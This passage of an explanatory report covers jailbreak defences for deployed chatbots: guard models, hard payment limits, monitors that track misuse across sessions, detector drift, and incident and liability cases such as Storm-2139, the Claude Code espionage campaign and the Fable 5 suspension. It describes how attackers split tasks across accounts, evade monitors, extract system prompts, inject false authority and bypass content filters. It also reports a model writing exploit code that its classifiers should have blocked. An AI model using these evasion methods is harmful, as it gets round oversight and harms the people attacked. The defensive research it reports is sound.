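Providers and testers had a similar argument in 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes a Meta spokesman who called one set of test results "meaningless" because the test didn't match what people usually experience with a chatbot. He said developers should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide specifically mentioned elections. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the ChatGPT and Claude apps sometimes answered voting questions more accurately than the developer versions had in an earlier test. However, Proof News asked each chatbot only six questions, and the models may have changed between the tests.

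### Guard models that apply a written policy

An operator can add its own classifier. Several companies offer ready-made ones, called guard models, that check a prompt or an answer against a policy. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, uses a list of hazard categories that an operator can edit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, is a reasoning model that checks text against a policy the operator writes. Cloud companies sell similar filters, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails.

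The pharmacy's policy might prohibit answers that offer, promise or confirm a price below the one on the attached list, but allow answers that quote a listed discount. The guard model reads the policy with each answer and decides whether the answer breaks it. When prices change, the pharmacy can replace the list without retraining anything. Without the list, the guard can't distinguish a real discount from an invented one.

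Some guard products detect attacks rather than broken rules. Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, is a small model that classifies jailbreak attempts based on known threats. It would probably not flag the customer with the late parcel, whose message looks like any other complaint. A guard that checks the answer against the price list could still catch the unlisted discount, and would also catch one the model offered by mistake.

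Simple pattern matching takes even less computation. Sobolik and George consider fixed filters a useful baseline but say they work only in the most trivial cases. A program could find "40% off" in an answer and compare it with the list, but it would miss an offer of two bottles for the price of one.

Nasr and colleagues found that guard products can fail against an attacker who adapts to them. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a general model given only instructions also missed some attacks and flagged some harmless security questions. A pricing rule may be easier to judge than a question about hacking, because a price is either on the list or not. The pharmacy can find out how well a guard applies its pricing rule by having staff label a few hundred of its own assistant's answers and comparing their labels with the guard's.

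Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, accept that no known approach prevents new attacks on language models. They compare their defence system to malware protection, which reduces risk through monitoring, several layers of defence and quick updates. An operator who buys such a service benefits from updates made after attacks on other customers, but the first company to face a new technique does not have that benefit.

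### A refund limit in the payment system

Operators can also use ordinary code to limit what the model is able to do, whatever it has agreed to. These limits don't depend on recognising an attack.

Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant to give refunds of up to $50 and to send anything larger to a member of staff. If that rule exists only in the system prompt and the assistant has full use of the payment system, a customer who persuades the model can get any amount. In a safer design, the model can only fill in a form with an order number and a sum. The payment system treats the form as if the customer had filled it in. It takes the customer's identity from the login, ignores anything the conversation says about who they are, and checks that the order is theirs. It then calculates the most it may pay automatically:

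limit = min(*A* − *R*, 50, 100 − *M*)

*A* is what the customer paid for the order, and *R* is what the pharmacy has already refunded on it. *M* is the customer's total automatic refunds over the past 30 days, which the pharmacy caps at $100.

Take a customer who paid $80 for an order, has already had $20 of it back, and has received $70 in automatic refunds this month. Her limit is

min(60, 50, 30) = $30

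She now convinces the assistant that she manages the shop, and it requests a refund of $400. This exceeds the payment system's $30 limit, so the system pays nothing and passes the request to a member of staff. If she got the assistant to request $30 instead, the system would pay it, but she could have got the same amount by falsely claiming that a bottle arrived broken, so the jailbreak gains her nothing extra.

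Without the monthly cap, an attacker could split a large refund into small ones, such as $50 on each of ten orders. The payment system keeps the running total itself, so starting a new conversation doesn't reset it. The system also has to update that total before it releases any money. Otherwise it could approve two simultaneous requests against the same remaining $30 and pay both.

The pharmacy can now calculate its worst case. Someone with 200 accounts could take at most $20,000 in 30 days and would first have to spend at least that much on orders.

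The same approach can protect customers' records. Sobolik and George recommend attaching the user's identity and permissions to every request so that each tool can check whether the user is allowed to take the requested action. They describe a flaw, reported by the security firm PromptArmor in August 2024, in which planted instructions could make Slack's AI return secret keys from private channels. That was a prompt injection, but the remedy also works against jailbreaks. If the pharmacy's database gives the assistant only the logged-in customer's prescriptions, an attacker can't get a neighbour's with any prompt and would have to steal the neighbour's login.

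Code is much less help when a rule forbids the answer itself. A refund has to pass through the payment system, where code can block it, but medical dosing or investment advice reaches the user as soon as the text appears. A pharmacy could have its software show the relevant paragraph of the leaflet, word for word, whenever someone asks about a dose, but a classifier would have to recognise the question, and it could make mistakes.

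### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these as routine renewals that follow guidelines. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that the system was due to start making decisions without direct human oversight once physicians had reviewed 250 cases.

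That same month, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the researchers first got the chatbot to disclose part of its system prompt and its knowledge cutoff date. They then gave it false medical guidance, supposedly issued after that date by an authority they had made up. The chatbot accepted the guidance because it had no way to verify it. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard's chief product officer called such targets some of the easiest he had ever broken.

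The chatbot was a different tool from the one Utah uses, and Doctronic replied that the chatbot's text cannot authorise a prescription. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-chief executive, said the Utah system identifies the drug from the patient's medical records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It covers a fixed list of 190 drugs that excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, and it checks doses against outside databases. A second AI system monitors conversations for risky behaviour.

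Mindgard could neither confirm nor refute this account because it had access only to the public chatbot. If Doctronic built the system as Pavelle describes, the attack would fail for the same reason as the $400 refund request. Persuading the model would not add a drug to the list or change a patient's record. An attack could still work wherever a person relies on what the model writes. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews each prescription, and Axios notes that a malicious user could influence the chatbot's medical summaries. A physician who trusted a false summary might approve a prescription that the software could not have approved alone.

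In October 2026, Utah began another pilot, which lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. The details in the table's last column come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review.

| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla Health's acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Which new treatment to prescribe |
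| What it can choose from | 190 drugs, none of them controlled | A short list of treatments for the skin |
| What physicians review | The first 250 cases | Every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, decisions up to the 500th patient afterwards, then a weekly sample |

It makes sense for the acne system to have a shorter list of treatments and a more gradual reduction in oversight, because a new prescription, unlike a renewal, has no earlier decision by a clinician for the software to look up. The list limits how harmful a prescription can be, but the system could still choose the wrong treatment from it, particularly if a patient gives false answers.

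Reviews of this size can detect common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 cases, 1.2% after 250 and 0.6% after 500. The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the first ones. Someone trying to trick the system may not be among the first few hundred patients, so the reviews are much better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about jailbreaks.

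### Who answers for a breach

A limit in the payment system stops the $400 payout, but the assistant may already have told the customer that the money is on its way. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by having the payment system generate the confirmation. Otherwise, the pharmacy may be held responsible for what the assistant wrote.

The best-known ruling on this question, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved no jailbreak. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. He booked two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

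Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

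Courts elsewhere don't have to follow a small-claims decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce. But the elements of the claim that succeeded, negligent misrepresentation, are useful for thinking about jailbreaks. The customer had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent in making the statement, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result.

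Someone who tricked the chatbot would probably fail to show reliance. The man who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to a one-dollar sale could hardly claim he believed the offer. The customer with the late parcel has a much stronger case if the pharmacy's assistant offers her 20% off and she orders because of it, since she asked a fair question and got a plausible answer. The operator might class both cases as jailbreaks or as failures of the same rule, even though only the man knew the offer was false.

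A jailbreak can also harm someone who took no part in it. If an attacker gets a pharmacy's AI assistant to disclose a neighbour's prescriptions, the pharmacy cannot defend itself against the neighbour's complaint by pointing to the attacker's dishonesty. It may also have to report the disclosure to a regulator.

In a much more serious case, OpenAI's defence centres on the argument that a user got around its safeguards. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters. Its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed him to support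 resources more than 100 times, but that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI also cited its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He and the family accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model involved, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

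OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the product had detected a danger many times and still continued the conversation. The circumvention argument is also weaker here than it would be for a fraudulent refund, because the safeguard was meant to protect the same person who got past it. A company that builds such a safeguard can expect some people in distress to try to avoid it.

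Related litigation has grown since. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI as of December 1, 2026. In the newest, a father alleges that his 15-year-old son asked ChatGPT directly whether he should kill himself, and that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the boy had disguised his intentions.

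A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product-liability law and its stricter standards. The families argue that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. The answer could greatly affect the circumvention argument, because American product-liability law often holds makers responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen.

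## Detecting misuse across sessions and accounts

Most classifiers judge a single exchange or conversation and carry no information over from one conversation to the next. They can therefore miss misuse that only becomes visible across several conversations.

A customer might ask for an unlisted discount in 40 separate chats in a week, wording the request differently each time. A single refusal is routine, but this pattern suggests that someone is searching for a jailbreak. The customer could spread the attempts over five accounts, which the pharmacy might connect through a shared delivery address. A thief might also steal the pharmacy's API key, the secret code its software sends with every request to the model, and use it to generate pictures. Even if a filter found nothing wrong with any one picture, the pictures would suggest misuse because a pharmacy's help window has no reason to generate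 them.

Divided tasks are harder to spot because there may be no refusals to count. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dividing a task helps an attacker, using 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-protected models refused and small open-weight models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and 18.7% under the best ordinary jailbreak. When a small model broke each question into harmless-looking parts, sent those to GPT-5 and worked out the answer from the replies, it got 45.3% right, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. On models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks often did as well as this method or better.

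### From a log entry to a closed account

When operators review use after the fact, they start with stored records. Microsoft describes this process for its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, in the *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) from its lawsuit against people who misused the service.

Azure stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Classifiers checked them for categories of harmful content and rated its severity. Other software then looked for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appeared. Microsoft employees could read only flagged material, and only with a manager's approval. They confirmed or corrected the software's results.

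Once Microsoft had confirmed enough abuse, it emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer did neither, or the abuse was severe or kept recurring, Microsoft could suspend or end access. Emailing customers before cutting off access makes sense for a business like the pharmacy, which may not know that one of its users is attacking the model, but it also warns an attacker who owns the account.

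If an attacker splits a task across two months, the 30-day limit means Microsoft may delete the first half before anyone connects it to the second. According to a post on Microsoft's Tech Community blog, the company stores even less for human review, setting aside only a sample of prompts after software flags a possible violation.

### Monitors that read a whole conversation

A monitor can check for a harmful task split across several requests by rereading the conversation whenever a new message arrives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on simulated conversations with AI agents. In 582 of them, the user split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests. Another 583 were harmless.

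The researchers also checked whether each flag came at a useful time. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the work before the agent had done anything harmful, and a flag at message 71 would come too late.

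The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, when they could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for what the requests add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
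| Quotations that a first model picks out of the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. An early flag can still be useful if it only sends the conversation to a reviewer, but it does more damage if it stops the user's work.

The monitors also flagged requests that the agent had refused. On most models, even monitors that were supposed to judge only the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because no harm followed, but someone reviewing the account might disagree, since a refused attempt is still evidence of what the user wanted.

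Real attacks are so rare that nearly all flags would be false at a 10% false-positive rate. The conversations were also artificial, and one model wrote all the agents' messages. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a much worse result for another monitor that reads conversations as they develop. That monitor caught 12.11% of successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely to be a successful attack than an unflagged one.

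### Connecting sessions from different accounts

Even a perfect monitor of single conversations can fail if the attacker uses a new account for each part of the task. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack and then a monitor to catch it. In the attack, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had the full goal and passed pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering work, to separate GPT-5.2 agents. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 36.7% to 40.0% with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

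The new monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The monitor keeps earlier requests in clusters, and it compares the new embedding *e* with the centre *c* of each cluster *j*:

similarity = *e* · *c*ⱼ

The monitor compares the request with existing clusters and adds it to the most similar one, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. If 100,000 earlier conversations form 500 clusters, this takes 500 comparisons instead of 100,000.

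The monitor adds up a cluster's highest suspicion scores to decide whether the cluster needs attention. For example, if it adds the top five scores and the threshold is 1.8, five requests that each score 0.4 total 2.0 and trigger a closer look, even though no single request would. A language model then reads the related material together and judges whether it belongs to one attack. This review is rare, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

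In a test with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. When set to catch 85% of attacks, the new monitor interfered with 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard one.

These improvements are useful, but they shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, so its operator should expect a smaller benefit.

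Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of its design. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to examine related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it had not been built to find, because the red-teamers reused variations of the same prompts under different user IDs. Changing accounts is therefore less effective if the attacker keeps using the same method.

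### Detectors that go out of date

A detector can become less accurate over time because attackers move on to new prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on the latest prompts, which it had labeled itself. Over the whole period, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

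Retraining the detector on its own judgements worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week the detector still recognised most of the new ones, and it could learn their unfamiliar features before the next change. The method also needed enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of this data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than a detector that was never retrained (98.0%).

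Self-training can't help with attacks that the detector doesn't recognise at all, so Piet and colleagues built a second check for them. It starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. The check removes the harmful request from each prompt and inserts ten others in turn, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the check treats the rest of the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

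The researchers tested both methods on suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' search program, none of which were in the training data. The second check caught 79% of the successful attacks, while the retrained detector caught only 14%. The check raises more false alarms than the detector does on familiar attacks, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

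The study may underestimate how quickly a detector now goes out of date. It covered only single-message jailbreaks by people who weren't trying to evade the detector, and it simulated most of the attacks by sampling 76 public prompts according to their popularity on a website.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

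The attackers posed as staff of legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Their software split each break-in into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and kept track of the overall plan. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. When the attackers extracted a database, for example, Claude might work for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes.

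According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company doesn't specify which signal came first, but the attackers sent thousands of requests, at times several per second. A human tester couldn't type that fast, and a classifier that processes only one exchange can't measure how quickly requests arrive.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse the large amount of data. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning an account right away limits the damage, but it may alert the attackers while they still have other accounts open. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

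The group had broken into some organisations before the monitoring detected it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the attackers had been active before it noticed them, so outsiders can't judge how quickly it responded. Some of the attackers' difficulties had nothing to do with safeguards. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

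### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In the espionage case, Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts. In late July 2024, however, Microsoft found people generating prohibited images with API keys stolen from its customers. Closing the accounts tied to those keys would have cut off the victims, and the thieves could have moved on to other keys.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools; providers adapted them and supplied them to others, often at several price levels; and users made the images. Many of the images were sexual, including images of celebrities made without their consent. The post says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but the complaint says Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all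 the keys.

The complaint alleges that the group's software let people with little technical skill generate images through a stolen key. The software tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer. It also showed users when Azure had rejected a prompt for breaking its content policy, which helped the group find ways around the filters. A second program passed requests to Azure, and the system could remove the data that identified an image as AI-generated. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images.

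On December 19, 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the claims included computer fraud, copyright violations and racketeering. A court order let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the US and other countries.

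After the seizure, some members blamed one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft considers this reaction evidence of a strong deterrent effect. It suggests that the lawsuit frightened people, but it doesn't show how many stopped. According to one tip sent to the lawyers, a single relay for stolen access had more than 3,500 users. If that is roughly right, most of the people involved were never defendants. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the action cut off the group's revenue but gives no figures.

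### Records that the provider doesn't have

Some customers have good reasons not to let a provider keep their prompts. A hospital, for example, may have no right to let Microsoft's employees read about its patients. Azure customers can apply to have abuse monitoring switched off, but they can't switch it off themselves, according to Salam (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's help forum. If Microsoft approves the application, it stores none of the customer's prompts or answers. According to Microsoft's documentation, its employees don't review that customer's traffic either.

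Content filtering is a separate setting, so Azure can still block an openly harmful request from such a customer. But nobody at Microsoft can later read the prompts to find a harmful task split across several requests. If a thief stole the hospital's key, Microsoft's billing records might still show a sudden rise in use, and the hospital could investigate if it kept its own logs. Anthropic's data-retention rule for its cyber verification programme avoids part of this problem.

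Providers have no records of what happens on an attacker's own computer. In both studies by Brown and colleagues, an open-weight model planned the attack and assembled the results, while the hosted model received only the harmless-looking parts. An attacker could run the open-weight model locally to keep the most incriminating part of the work out of the provider's logs.

Better monitoring across accounts also reduces users' privacy, because a provider has to compare the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong to find a few coordinated attackers. Deleting records sooner protects those people but makes slow attacks harder to find.

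### Account bans and people who come back

Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign doesn't include the number of accounts the company banned. Malpedia, a malware index run by a German research institute, lists 37 group labels for another Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*, but the number of bans can't be worked out from those labels because a group might use one account or several hundred.

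The total number of accounts a provider bans is an incomplete measure of misuse. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts in a month, they could belong to 10,000 people or to one person with a program that opens accounts automatically. Readers couldn't tell from the total how many attackers the provider had missed or how many innocent customers it had banned. An increase could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. Figures for how many bans the provider reversed on appeal, and how many banned users it later found under new accounts, would be more informative.

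Banned users can buy new accounts as well as open them. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that Microsoft acted against in September 2023, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold accounts and tools for getting past sign-up checks. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. Criminals can produce accounts in enormous numbers, which lets banned users replace theirs cheaply. But these were general Microsoft accounts, so the figures don't measure how many people return to AI services after a ban.

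## Judging, fixing and disclosing a reported jailbreak

Banning an account stops one user, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else who knows it. To stop the jailbreak itself, a company has to confirm that it works, decide how urgently to fix it, and change the product without breaking it for honest users.

### Confirming that a jailbreak works

Suppose a customer emails the pharmacy a screenshot of its assistant accepting an expired discount code. The screenshot leaves out the earlier messages, so the pharmacy has to find the conversation in its logs and repeat it on the live product, with the same system prompt and filters. A single refusal is weak evidence against the customer's report. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, as Hughes and colleagues found when they repeated their successful prompts, the chance that *n* tries all fail is 0.7^*n*, or 70% for one try and about 4% for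 nine.

Security companies also look for jailbreaks that nobody has reported to them. Swanda and colleagues, who work at Cisco, describe a system that collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability databases every night. It gives each item a priority score:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the models it affects, and *S* is the credibility of the source. *E* combines how easy the attack is to use with how easily Cisco could build a defence against it. The final score runs from 0 to 5, and analysts review items above a threshold.

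A ready-made template for attacking a popular model, posted on a security blog, might get *T* = 4, *M* = 5, *S* = 3 and *E* = 5, for a score of 4. If the same technique appeared in a research paper and needed a specially trained attacker model, it might get 1 for both *S* and *E*, and the score would fall to about 2.7.

The formula gives the source's credibility as much weight as the technique, and Cisco rates papers that haven't been peer reviewed as less credible. This keeps analysts from spending time on theoretical attacks, but suffix search and many-shot jailbreaking both first appeared in such papers.

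### A quick rule, then a retrained classifier

The pharmacy can contain its own problem in minutes by having the payment system reject expired codes. Where ordinary code can't enforce the rule, the company needs a filter that recognises the attack.

Cisco's fastest filter is a pattern rule written in YARA, a tool that security analysts use to identify malware. A rule might block any prompt that contains two phrases from a circulating template. Analysts can predict its effects by running it over stored prompts to see which ones it would have blocked. It works best against copied prompts, because a customer who invents her own story about a late parcel would share no wording with anyone else's attack.

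Retraining the classifier is the slower repair. Cisco's software generates training examples by applying the new technique to a collection of harmful requests, so there is no need to wait for more real attacks. Releasing a retrained classifier takes several days to several weeks, and the pattern rule provides some protection in the meantime.

### Learning from one example

A company that has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one example of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether that is enough to build a defence. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known attacks, including Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking. A language model then summarised the strategy behind each example and tried to imitate it 1,000 times, with different forbidden requests. The researchers call this "jailbreak proliferation". They used the imitations,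 along with harmless prompts, to build five kinds of defence around GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

The best defence was a retrained version of Llama Guard 2, a guard model that screened the prompts. It reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold when the same attacks carried new requests, and more than 15-fold on variants it hadn't seen, such as a request in Morse code after training on one in a cipher. Pattern rules written by a language model reduced the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants.

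Without the imitations, attacks on the retrained guard succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts to imitate each attack, the average fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less, and not consistently.

The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests after retraining. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so it could not improve just by blocking more of everything. The harmless prompts in training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that the guard probably learned in part to recognize WildChat prompts, so it might refuse more harmless requests in a different product.

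The 15-fold figure is more realistic, since an attacker whose prompt stops working will usually change it. Even that figure may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the variants themselves, while a real attacker could keep adapting the prompt until it got past the new guard. Attacks adapted in this way beat nearly all the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

The value of rapid response also depends on how quickly an attack does harm. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has seen it. A fix on the second day may still prevent a crime that takes hundreds of exchanges to carry out, but if one answer is enough, the fix protects only later victims. The pharmacy can bear the loss from a day of unlisted discounts, but it can't undo the disclosure of a neighbour's prescriptions.

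### Testing the fix on honest users

A hurried fix can do more damage than the jailbreak. Swanda and colleagues mention the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed Windows computers worldwide in July 2024.

To avoid a similar failure, Cisco first runs each new filter over its stored prompts and compares the results with those of the old version. A retrained classifier then runs in "shadow mode", where it classifies live traffic but blocks nothing. If the results look right, Cisco moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version running so that it can switch back immediately.

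The comparison is reliable only if the stored prompts are labelled accurately. Suppose Cisco wants a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but 0.5% of the prompts labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect classifier would flag those attacks and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, ten times the target. Cisco therefore combines the judgements of several language models with human labels and the results of its pattern rules.

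The pharmacy can run a smaller version of the same test. To be 95% confident that a new filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, it would need to run the filter on about 6,000 honest messages without a false alarm. This follows from the 3/*n* rule that applied to Utah's prescription reviews.

Swanda and colleagues describe Cisco's procedures in detail but give no figures for how much the procedures speed up responses or how many attacks they stop.

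### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak took a leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and releases Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| June 12 | The US government issues an export-control order, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
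| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The order followed the report by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, whether they lived inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

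Most of what is public about the government's concern comes from Anthropic. According to the company, the letter cited national security but gave no details, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The White House wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic replied that probably no provider could currently build such guardrails, and the theoretical results on jailbreaks support this view.

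The government still had some reason for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When someone gets past them within days of launch, asking what else the same method might give access to is reasonable.

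Anthropic argued mainly that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models could do the same work. It added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It also argued that no leading provider could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

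Anthropic's account became less favourable to its own product over time. In its June 12 statement, the company mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities. By June 30, it was also reporting that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them. The practical danger was probably low, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. But Anthropic's cyber classifiers should have stopped it, because exploit development is on the company's own list of tasks for them to block.

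The software developer Willison reacted to the order with "Well this is nuts". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Few consumer products do this now. An operator that builds on a model covered by such an order could lose access to it overnight, even if the operator's own safeguards worked well.

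Anthropic got the model back into service by retraining the classifier, which then blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only the reported technique, and experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that a rewritten version of it would succeed more often. The government therefore accepted much less than guardrails that nobody could circumvent. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to be offline for so long.

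Anthropic also promised the government that it will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and give them earlier access to models that are a major advance in areas relevant to national security. It is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

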